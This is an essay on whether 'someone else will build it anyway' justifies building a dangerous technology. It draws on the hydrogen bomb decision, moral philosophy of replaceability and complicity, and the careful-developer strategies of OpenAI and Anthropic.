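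The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, put the chance of developing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even. None of the eight members present supported a crash programme. In the same report they recommended producing more material for atomic bombs, but they thought a hydrogen bomb, hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, could only be used to kill civilians on a vast scale. Six of them said the United States should never build it.

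They also answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build one anyway. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Russians from trying, and that if the Russians ever used such a weapon, the United States could make a comparable reprisal with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test even without inspections. A broken pledge would then do limited harm, because the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

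This is a strong reply to the claim that the United States had no choice, but its weak point was the forecast. The majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade. The Soviets tested a first version after about four years and a much better one after about six.

York recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union would eventually build one. When President Harry Truman met his three advisers on the question on 31 January 1950, he had already made up his mind, according to Oxford University Press, and the meeting took seven minutes. One official present recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when told that they could, said there was no choice. Truman announced the same day that work would continue. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed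 to passing atomic secrets to Moscow, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) says the Fuchs case definitely influenced the March order.

Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the Americans had no information about a Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until its first test in August 1953. They had guessed correctly that there was one. Soviet physicists had been studying the idea since 1945, and in the autumn of 1948 Andrei Sakharov thought of a workable design made of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel.

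Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* uses Russian archives to explain why the Soviet Union was studying the hydrogen bomb. In March 1948 Fuchs gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of an American design. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the United States might be close to a major advance, and within three months they had ordered official research on a hydrogen bomb. The American design did not work, and nobody in the United States found one that did until 1951. The Soviet leaders had made much the same mistake as Compton in 1942, by treating a rival's research as a sign that a weapon was on its way.

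Soviet research on the hydrogen bomb remained fairly small. In June 1949 a conference of weapons scientists recommended expanding it, but Lavrenti Beria, who was in charge, made no new administrative decisions until the day of Truman's announcement. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, reports that a Soviet committee took up the matter within four days. On 26 February 1950 the government ordered a one-megaton bomb. Beria told Stalin that it would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed one because its enemy was going to have one.

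A very large American test in March 1954 also convinced the Soviet scientists that a more efficient design was possible, and they worked out their own version within about two months. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, conclude that spies had told the scientists little of value and that they probably reached their design by developing Sakharov's layered one. They could therefore have built a hydrogen bomb without copying one, but the American programme gave them a reason to hurry and, later, confidence that a better design existed.

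Sakharov doubted that Stalin would have held back if Truman had. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. He was not present when they made such decisions, but he knew some of the people who were, and I think he was probably right.

Even if the Soviet Union would still have built a hydrogen bomb without an American one, perhaps a few years later, it does not follow that the United States had to build one first. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, in 1953, had a yield of about 400 kilotons. The United States had tested an ordinary fission bomb of similar power the year before and had about 1,000 atomic bombs. It could have waited for a Soviet test before starting a crash programme. York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, thought the committee's advice was basically correct.

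Better intelligence would probably not have changed Truman's decision. A full report on the Soviet programme in January 1950 would have described a few groups of theorists with one good idea and no orders to build a weapon. Supporters of the Super would have said this proved their point, and the committee could have replied that there was still time to propose a pledge. No spy could have found out what Stalin would do if the United States held back, because he had not yet had to decide.

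### Do people come to approve of what they think is certain?

People who expect something to happen may also start to like it more, and so become less willing to oppose it. A week before the 2000 American presidential election, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost asked 288 people how desirable it would be for George W. Bush or Al Gore to win. Participants first read one of several forecasts, ranging from a clear Bush victory to a clear Gore victory. When a candidate seemed more likely to win, both his supporters and his opponents rated his presidency more favourably, an effect the researchers called anticipatory rationalisation. The forecasts did not affect the ratings of people who supported neither party. The researchers found the same pattern in an experiment with 203 students about changes in tuition fees, when the change was large enough to matter to them.

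Kristin Laurin, another psychologist, published three field studies in 2018 that compared people's attitudes in the days before and after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favorably once it was in force. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favorably after his inauguration. Before Ontario banned smoking in places such as restaurant patios and playgrounds, smokers said they did about 15% of their smoking there. After the ban, they remembered having done only about 8% there, as if to persuade themselves that they had lost very little.

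Together, the three settings make a reasonable conceptual replication of the 2002 result, and Laurin preregistered one of the studies. Attitudes can change for other reasons around an event in the news, but she tested and rejected several alternative explanations. Her results also imply that a forecast has only part of the effect of the change itself, because people had known for weeks or months that these changes were coming and their attitudes still shifted when the changes arrived.

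Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons had found an exception in 2012. They told participants that a government was going to lower speed limits in cities. Those told the change was certain supported it more than a comparison group did, but those told it still had a small chance of failing supported it less. People seem to react against a restriction they might still avoid. Telling the public that a technology is inevitable could therefore produce either acceptance or resistance, depending on whether people fully believe it.

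It is unclear how far this applies to experts. The participants could do almost nothing about an election result or a smoking ban, and a junior engineer at a large company may feel similarly powerless over the company's plans. According to Holloway, Soviet physicists felt after Hiroshima that the real responsibility lay with the Americans, who had built and used the bomb first. This sounds like rationalisation, although the physicists also sincerely believed that their country needed a deterrent.

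The experiments are a poor guide to governments, which can often change the outcome and have staff whose job is to question forecasts. Rating a policy a little more favourably is also very different from spending years and billions of dollars on a weapon. Rationalisation may help explain why so few people object once a project is under way, but it explains much less about why Truman or Stalin began one.

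### How a forecast can bring itself about

In 1948 Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and all withdraw their money.

A forecast about a technology can help make itself true. If investors expect the technology soon, they fund companies that would otherwise have seemed premature. Students train for jobs at those companies, suppliers build factories, and rivals start their own projects to avoid being left behind. Each of these steps makes the technology more likely and gives other people another reason to believe the forecast. Computer chips are a well-known example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, which he later revised to every two years.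 Chip makers and their suppliers came to use the prediction as a schedule, so each could count on the others' equipment being ready in time.

Suppose ten companies could develop a technology, and each will invest only if it thinks there is at least an even chance of success within ten years. If all ten invest, the chance is 90%, and if none does, it is 10%. A respected forecaster who announces a 90% chance will lead all ten to invest, which makes her forecast correct. If she had announced 10%, none would have invested, and that forecast would also have been correct.

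A self-fulfilling forecast can therefore be accurate. The customers in Merton's example were wrong about the bank when the rumour began, but our forecaster is never wrong, because she allows for the effect of her own announcement. Her accuracy doesn't show that the technology would have arrived whatever people believed. Either forecast would be accurate if she announced it, so she can choose between them only by which future she prefers.

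Believing that a technology will be built does not guarantee that it will be. Japan's Fifth Generation project failed even though it attracted money, talent and foreign imitators. A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Kennedy's fear that nuclear weapons would spread may have done so by encouraging governments to stop it. But AI's development has depended partly on forecasts. The forecast in Altman's 2015 email led to OpenAI, whose success then persuaded other companies to spend far more.

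Anyone told that a technology is coming can ask the forecaster how likely it is to arrive by a certain date if everyone keeps working on it, and how likely if the leading developers stop. In the example above, these chances are 90% and 10%. A forecaster who gives nearly the same number for both is claiming that the technology's arrival does not depend on those developers, and she needs evidence about who would replace them. If the numbers are far apart, the developers cannot use the first to show that their decisions make no difference.

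## Is it permissible to build what someone else would build anyway?

Even if a technology will arrive whatever any one person does, it could still be wrong for that person to help build it. Philosophers often discuss this using a story Bernard Williams invented in 1973. George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry, but his health is poor and he can't find a job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would go to another young chemist without such scruples, who would probably pursue the research more eagerly.

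### George's integrity

Consequentialists believe that the right action is the one with the best results. Utilitarians, who measure results by people's well-being, seem bound to tell George to take the job in chemical weapons research, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, doubts that this is the right answer. He argues that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that we are each specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. He connects this idea with integrity, which here means living by one's deepest commitments. If George must work on weapons whenever someone worse would otherwise do it, other people's plans determine his career, and his opposition to chemical warfare could require him to take part in it.

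George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, so he can't treat it as just another unpleasant feeling to weigh against the salary. A utilitarian might call him squeamish, but Williams answers that this criticism only invites him to look at the situation as a utilitarian would.

Jonathan Glover replied in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) that moral feelings can mislead us. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and he loses no integrity by ignoring the guilt. Glover also pointed out that Williams's view assumes that causing harm is worse than knowingly allowing the same harm, which many consequentialists deny.

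Williams shows that George still has a reason to refuse the job even if an eager rival would take it. But he doesn't show how strong that reason is, and George's children would also suffer if George refused.

### Stealing one bean at a time

Glover worried that the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will" would permit too much. Someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or in a concentration camp, so if the excuse justified a scientist's work on weapons, it would justify those jobs and almost any other.

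Glover separates the excuse that someone else would do it anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the villagers' 100 bowls, which hold 100 beans apiece. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, we should count each contribution as a fraction of the total, even if nobody could notice it alone, so each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm.

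This argument resolves the bandit case but not George's, because someone else would take George's job if he refused it. If another bandit were likewise waiting outside the village to replace anyone who dropped out, the villagers would lose the same number of beans whether or not a given bandit took part.

Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks it doesn't help to ask George instead what would happen if everyone did the same. The results would be terrible if all chemists worked on weapons, but George proposes to do so only because someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. If every chemist followed that rule, there would be no more weapons research than before. Leaving the rival out of the description of George's choice would mean ignoring what other people will do, which can be disastrous. A country that disarmed because the world would be better if everyone disarmed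 might be destroyed if nobody else did.

### The firing squad

Suppose five soldiers shoot an innocent prisoner at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have killed him. Philosophers call such a death overdetermined, because it had more than one sufficient cause. Each soldier can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway. If this excused each soldier, none of them would have done anything wrong, even though together they killed an innocent man.

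In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed a similar case with two gunmen and argued that each acts wrongly because of what they do together. He withdrew part of this in *What We Together Do* (1988). By then he thought that, if we judge only by actual results, the group acts wrongly because it could have spared the victim, but neither member does, because neither could have saved him alone. These judgments are consistent, since a group can also be strong when each of its members is weak.

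Parfit did not think this made the gunmen innocent. If each fired without knowing about the other, each was attempting murder. If they planned it together, each did wrong by agreeing, because his agreement made the other more likely to shoot. If they had no plan, each should have held back if there was even a slight chance that the other would, since holding back could not have made things worse for the victim and might have saved him.

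Suppose each of the other four soldiers in the firing squad has an independent 10% chance of refusing. A soldier who quietly refuses then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving the prisoner. If he refuses openly, and this raises each of the others' chances of refusing to 50%, his chance of saving the prisoner rises to 1 in 16. He may face a court martial either way, but he has much more reason to accept it if he refuses openly.

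George's case differs because his refusal could make things worse. Parfit compares people in such cases to climbers on the lower of two peaks, who would each go downhill by moving alone but could all reach higher ground by moving together. The assurance game between countries has the same structure. The comparison gives George a reason to look for an agreement among chemists, but not a reason to refuse if no agreement is possible.

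### How much can one researcher change the date?

Even if a technology is certain to arrive, people can affect when it does. If 1,000 comparable researchers together bring a technology forward by two years (17,520 hours), each brings it forward by about 17.5 hours on average.

This assumes that nobody would replace a researcher who stayed away. If a substitute would do 90% as much, joining brings the technology forward by only 1.75 hours. If the substitute would do more than the researcher, as George's rival would, joining delays the technology.

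Even such small amounts can matter a great deal if the technology is harmful enough. The table is based on the assumption that the technology would cause 100,000 deaths a year from the day it arrived.

| Work a substitute would do, compared with the researcher | Effect of joining on the arrival date | Effect on deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.5 hours earlier | 200 more |
| 50% | 8.8 hours earlier | 100 more |
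| 90% | 1.75 hours earlier | 20 more |
| 99% | About 10 minutes earlier | 2 more |
| 100% | No change | No change |
| 110% | 1.75 hours later | 20 fewer |

A researcher who is 90% replaceable is right that she makes little difference to when the technology arrives. But 20 deaths would be a terrible result of one person's choice of job. Glover calls it an illusion of context when a problem is so large that we overlook effects we would normally think very important.

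However, 17.5 hours is an average, and the effect of one more or one fewer researcher could be quite different. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) considers actions that usually have no effect but occasionally have a large one. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't affect the order, but one in 25 triggers the slaughter of 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know where she is in the sequence should therefore expect her purchase to cause one chicken's death on average.

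Research can work in the same way. Suppose a company releases new models every three months (about 2,190 hours). Losing 17.5 hours of progress would usually not delay a release, but about once in 125 times it would cause the company to miss one and wait another three months. The average delay would still be 17.5 hours.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that we often know enough to rule out such averages. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print more the next month only if he sold over 18,000. One extra customer has almost no chance of pushing sales over that number, so her expected effect on production is close to zero. Similarly, if researchers always finish weeks before a release, or spend much of their time waiting for computer chips, losing one of them may not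 delay the release.

Budolfson is right that nobody can work out one person's effect just by dividing the total among everyone involved. That person's effect could be smaller or larger than an equal share. A specialist whose colleagues are all waiting for her results might delay a project by months if she left, unless somebody could quickly take over.

Kagan himself rejects treating a person's share of a result as the difference she makes. Suppose five people save 25 lives, but four of them could have saved everyone. If the fifth took credit for five lives, she could justify joining the others instead of saving someone else who would otherwise die. The same mistake can exaggerate a researcher's guilt, because her share of the speed-up is 17.5 hours even if the project would have been just as fast without her.

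There may also be harms to which no single act makes a meaningful difference. Kagan describes a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which increases the current by too little for the victim to feel. He thinks consequentialists can deal with such cases too, though they need a more complicated argument. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, disagrees, arguing that some acts have no chance of making a difference and that others have a chance so small that we can ignore it in practice.

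Nefsky argues that we can help to bring something about without making the difference ourselves. She uses Parfit's example of 10,000 people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. Each pint gives every man only one more drop, too little to feel, yet it would be odd to say that the donors weren't helping. If she is right, researchers could help to cause a disaster even if none of them noticeably changed when it happened. But critics doubt that an act can help if the result would have been the same without it.

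### Replacing one person and replacing everyone

People who say "someone else will do it" often wrongly infer that because any one person could be replaced, all of them could be replaced at once. In the same way, a driver with one spare wheel can replace any one of the car's four wheels, but not all four.

Suppose the 1,000 researchers have 50 equally good substitutes waiting for jobs. Any one researcher could leave without delaying the technology. If all 1,000 left, the 50 substitutes would work at only a twentieth of the pace, assuming that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, and the technology would arrive about 1.9 years later. That is an average delay of 16.6 hours for each person who left, even though each could truthfully have said that their own departure would change nothing.

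The first 50 departures have no effect, but each later one delays the technology. A researcher who expects many colleagues to leave therefore has more reason to think that her own departure will delay it.

When each frontier developer says that someone else would build advanced AI anyway, it mostly means the other frontier developers. Its claim therefore doesn't show what would happen if they all stopped.

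Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, distinguishes open cases, where the result still depends on what people do, from closed ones. George's case is closed because Williams tells us that someone else will take the job. She thinks we have stronger or additional reasons to act when a case is open. This makes George a poor model for many real researchers. One researcher may be unable to change whether a technology arrives, even though its arrival depends on what they all do, and each of them has some influence over the others.

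### Complicity

A person is complicit in someone else's wrongdoing if he shares responsibility for it because he contributed to it. Arms dealers often try to escape this charge with the excuse George's older colleague used, that someone else would do it anyway. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said that if Britain stopped its arms exports, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", according to Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*.

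*Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) explains why the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway sounds so weak. An arms dealer who makes a sale adds a deal of his own and prevents one that a rival would have made. He can't subtract one from the other and say that he has done nothing, because he has to answer for his own deals in a way that he doesn't have to answer for his rival's. He can use the rival's deal to justify his own only if he made the sale in order to prevent the rival's, and most arms dealers sell weapons to make money.

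Under this condition, George may be able to defend taking the job by pointing to what the more eager chemist would have done, but only if he takes it to keep that chemist out. He can't use this defence if he takes the job for the salary and mentions the rival only when people criticise him. Hinton's "normal excuse" for his AI research seems to fail the same test, since he didn't say he had done the work to stop somebody else from doing it. Altman's 2015 email comes closer to passing, because he wrote that one reason to start was to keep Google from being first.

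Consequentialists can fairly ask why George's motive should matter if the laboratory produces the same weapons either way. One answer is that his motive affects what he will do later. If the rival lost interest or the government banned the research, George would resign if he had taken the job only to keep the rival out, but he would probably stay if he had taken it for the money.

Some philosophers think complicity doesn't require making a difference. Katz (2023) argues in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* that a customer contributes causally to a company's wrongdoing even when so many other people buy its products that one purchase changes nothing. This fits the firing squad well, since each soldier's bullet helps kill the prisoner.

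But not every contribution matters morally. In an example from Nefsky, two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by puts in $5 and another puts in $10, which buys three bars. A third has only a quarter. Adding it would make her one of the contributors but wouldn't buy any more food, and she has no moral reason to add it just to be included. Nefsky infers that merely adding to a total isn't enough to give someone a moral reason to contribute.

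The laboratory would use George's results to develop weapons, even though it could have got similar results from someone else. A worker can be replaceable and still contribute to a project. George's work would therefore differ from the quarter, and he could not use the vending machine example as an excuse.

### What experts owe, and what refusal can achieve

Experts have more responsibility than most people partly because they are harder to replace. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested a model in which people imagine someone else in a person's place and ask whether things would have turned out differently. The model predicts that we hold people more responsible when they are harder to replace. The inevitability argument is a poor excuse for a scientist with rare skills, though the link between replaceability and responsibility may explain why it is tempting.

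Experts also know about dangers that outsiders can't easily judge. Other people may take an engineer's presence on a project as an endorsement, so one who thinks the technology is dangerous but joins because it is coming anyway should say so publicly if she can, as Hubinger does.

Refusing can influence people too. Glover thinks that if a scientist takes a weapons job, her colleagues may come to see such research as more respectable. If she refuses on principle, she slightly improves the moral climate of science. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". She can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite, and look for more useful research that the person who takes the job instead might never have done.

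He also warns against taking the job while planning to work as slowly as possible. To avoid being fired, the scientist would have to deceive her colleagues for years, and she might find it hard to stay honest in the rest of her life.

Williams is less hopeful that refusing will influence others. He thinks George's decision is too private to set an example, and that other chemists have probably made up their minds already. He may well be right about George. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do more good by taking the job, whereas someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could make a big difference by refusing. Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not stop the work.

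Even a modest influence can add up. If each person who refuses persuades half a person on average to do the same, one refusal eventually leads to two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If each persuades 0.9 of a person, the total is ten. Some of those persuaded may be people who would otherwise have taken the empty jobs, so a public refusal can also make researchers harder to replace. Nobody has measured how many others each refusal persuades in AI, and for most people the number is probably much lower.

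### The case for the builder

Refusing to take part can be selfish. In Williams's other well-known example, a traveller in South America named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot the other one himself. Williams says it isn't obvious that Jim should accept, but he doesn't say that Jim should refuse.

Glover thinks Jim should accept. If Jim refused because he couldn't bring himself to kill, we might admire his character and still think he had made the wrong decision. If he refused in order to preserve his integrity, when accepting would save nineteen lives, he would be valuing his own virtue far too highly. Glover compares this attitude to that of a wicked old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel uses an onion to pull her from a lake of fire, but when other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away,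 shouting that the onion is hers. The onion breaks, and she falls back in.

The comparison is strongest when refusing would clearly hurt someone. The villagers beg Jim to accept, and he knows exactly how many will die if he doesn't. A researcher deciding whether to join an AI company rarely knows so precisely what would happen if she refused, and the people she might put at risk haven't asked her to take the job.

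A builder may also think her critics are wrong about the technology. Practical Ethics' *But it will happen anyway* points out that people once condemned many practices we now accept, so we should be less sure of our objections to new ones. This is a good reason for humility, but the fact that people will get used to a technology doesn't make it acceptable, since their moral judgement could also get worse. The article adds that someone who thinks a technology is only moderately wrong may do more good by reducing its harms than by campaigning hopelessly against it.

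Finally, refusing to build a beneficial technology also harms people. If a technology would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by 1.75 hours would lead to about 20 deaths. A researcher who could speed up a cure but refused to, so as to avoid complicity, would bear serious responsibility for the delay. If the technology might also cause deaths, she has to weigh them against the lives it might save, and she could reasonably decide to build it.

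But this defence is hard to combine with the claim that someone else would do the work anyway. If a substitute would have caused the same harm at the same time, the substitute would also have produced the same benefits, so the builder can't use her replaceability to avoid blame and still take credit for the lives saved. If she is perfectly replaceable, the only benefits that count in favour of taking the job are what she and her family gain from it and whatever good her substitute does elsewhere. Those might be enough to justify George, whose family badly needs the money. They give a well-paid engineer with other job offers very little reason to work on something she believes is dangerous, unless she would build it differently from the person who would replace her.

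## Is it better that a careful developer builds it first?

A company that would build a technology more safely than its rivals has a better defence than one that would build it no more safely. It can accept that the technology is dangerous, assume that others will build it anyway, and conclude that a careful developer should be among the leaders. The founders of two leading AI companies used this version of the inevitability argument to justify starting them.

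### How OpenAI and Anthropic used the argument

Altman stated the idea in one sentence in a 2015 email, and OpenAI's founders stated it more formally that December when they announced the organisation. They wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution "which can prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that advocating good policy and safety would not be enough, and that it also had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities." It worried that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. This implies that OpenAI wanted a careful developer to build AGI first, even if that developer was not OpenAI.

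Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave a scientific reason for working at the frontier. Some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety techniques work only on large models, so researchers who stayed far behind might be studying the wrong systems. Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because research meant to improve safety could also bring dangerous technology into use sooner.

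Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the rush to release chatbots by a few months, but could not prevent it.

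Anthropic has also stated the inevitability premise openly. In a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a Hacker News commenter, the company reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It calls this "a calculated bet". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "middle way" between building AI recklessly fast and not building it. Amodei thinks that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers.

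### The race to the top

A careful developer can reduce the danger by building the technology first, or perhaps by making its rivals more careful. Amodei calls this second route a "race to the top". In his fullest account of it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its practices if they want to hire the same people. Anthropic's risk reports also help the public oversee the whole industry.

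He gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but it is one chief executive's account, and he doesn't name any specific practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about such things.

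Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company does more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A company could therefore give up some of its lead without giving up all of its influence.

### When does a careful entrant reduce the risk?

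Suppose that if the careful company stays out, somebody else will certainly build advanced AI, with a 20% risk of disaster. If the company enters, it has a one-in-three chance of building it first, with a risk of only 10%. But the extra competition makes its rivals hurry, which raises their risk to 25%. The total risk is then 1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 25%, or 20%, the same as if the company had stayed out, even though it is much safer than its rivals.

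The next table changes one number at a time.

| Risk without the entrant | Entrant's chance of winning | Entrant's own risk | Rivals' risk after entry | Total risk after entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1/3 | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| 20% | 1/3 | **5%** | 25% | 18.3% |
| 20% | 1/3 | **15%** | 25% | 21.7% |
| 20% | **1/2** | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |
| 20% | **1/4** | 10% | 25% | 21.3% |
| 20% | 1/3 | 10% | **20%** | 16.7% |
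| 20% | 1/3 | 10% | **30%** | 23.3% |
| **15%** | 1/3 | 10% | 25% | 20% |

Let *b* be the risk if the careful developer stays out, *p* its chance of winning if it enters, *c* the risk if it wins, and *r* the risk if a rival wins after it enters. Entry reduces the total risk only if *p*(*b* − *c*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*r* − *b*). The left side is the expected benefit of replacing a more dangerous winner, and the right side is the expected harm from making the rivals more dangerous.

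If an entrant has a one-in-three chance of winning, its rivals are twice as likely to win, so each percentage point that its entry adds to their risk cancels out two points of extra safety in its own model. An entrant with a one-in-ten chance would need nine points of extra safety to offset the same increase. A small, careful company should therefore worry more about how its entry affects its rivals' risk than about perfecting its own model.

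The same arithmetic explains the appeal of the race to the top. If entry reduced the rivals' risk to 17% instead of raising it, the total risk would fall to 14.7%. Even if the entrant had no chance of winning, the total would fall to 17%. This is a reason to be influential, but it is a reason to lead only if the influence gained by leading lowers risk by more than the added haste raises it.

In the last row, the technology is not inevitable. If there was a one-in-four chance that nobody else would have built it, the risk without the entrant was 15%, not 20%, and entry adds five percentage points. Changing that probability affects the answer more than an equal change in either of the other two risks. It is also the hardest number to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the entrant. A company that treats the technology as certain to arrive is making the assumption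 that most favours its own case for building it.

### Have rivals become more careful or more hurried?

Some safety practices have clearly spread. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's theory. However, the British government had asked companies for such policies before its 2023 AI summit, and an outside evaluation group had helped develop the idea, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for the spread.

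The clearest recent example of a competitor copying a developer's public commitment is outside inspection. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's response that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same". OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced agreements with four outside groups in November. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), though mostly critical, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

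There is also good evidence that careful entrants make others hurry. OpenAI started as the careful alternative to Google, which had built chatbots before 2022 but had not released them widely. ChatGPT's success led Google's managers to declare a "code red", and Google released a rival product within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

Anthropic's position has also shifted. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and left in the summer of 2026, recalls in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. According to a Chinese summary of his letter, *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), he thinks this sped up the race and may have driven OpenAI and Google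 to concentrate on self-improving AI.

Zarkesh may be right about the direction of the effect, but its size is unclear. OpenAI and Google were already racing each other, and both had strong reasons to use AI in their own research. An extra competitor usually matters less in a crowded field, so OpenAI's entry in 2015 probably did more to start the race than Anthropic's did in 2021. Anthropic's effect has presumably grown as it has become one of the leaders.

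Promises to hold back have not lasted as well as promises to test and report. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. One complaint is that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop alone if it could not show that the risks were under control. Others concern the company's $500 billion in deals for computing power and its heavy use of AI to speed up AI research.

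Amodei answered that Anthropic needed the flexibility and that its computing deals were ordinary business. He also gave his own list, which he thinks far outweighs Calvin's. It includes Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, its delay of its Mythos model, its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that the company gave up a good deal by making these choices, though he suspects it had less choice in several cases than outsiders could see.

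Both lists can be accurate. A company can make large sacrifices for safety and still refuse to fall behind. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had said "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this and two other matters better. Taken literally, the remark contradicts Amodei's later footnote. It would also give every company that cares about safety a reason to try to be first.

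Another reason to lead is that a company that is far ahead can pause to work on safety without being overtaken. CA23 suggests that this is Anthropic's plan, but predicts that the company will have less than a month to spare. If so, Anthropic will have spent years helping to speed up the field in return for a few weeks to make its most dangerous models safe.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

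He therefore objects to the careful-builder argument rather than to carelessness. In a *Scoop* interview with Mills (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing on.

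Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his account is more reliable on the company's reasoning than on what it has done. But colleagues who stayed confirmed much of what he said. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that companies keep building partly for commercial reasons and partly because they fear "less responsible" rivals.

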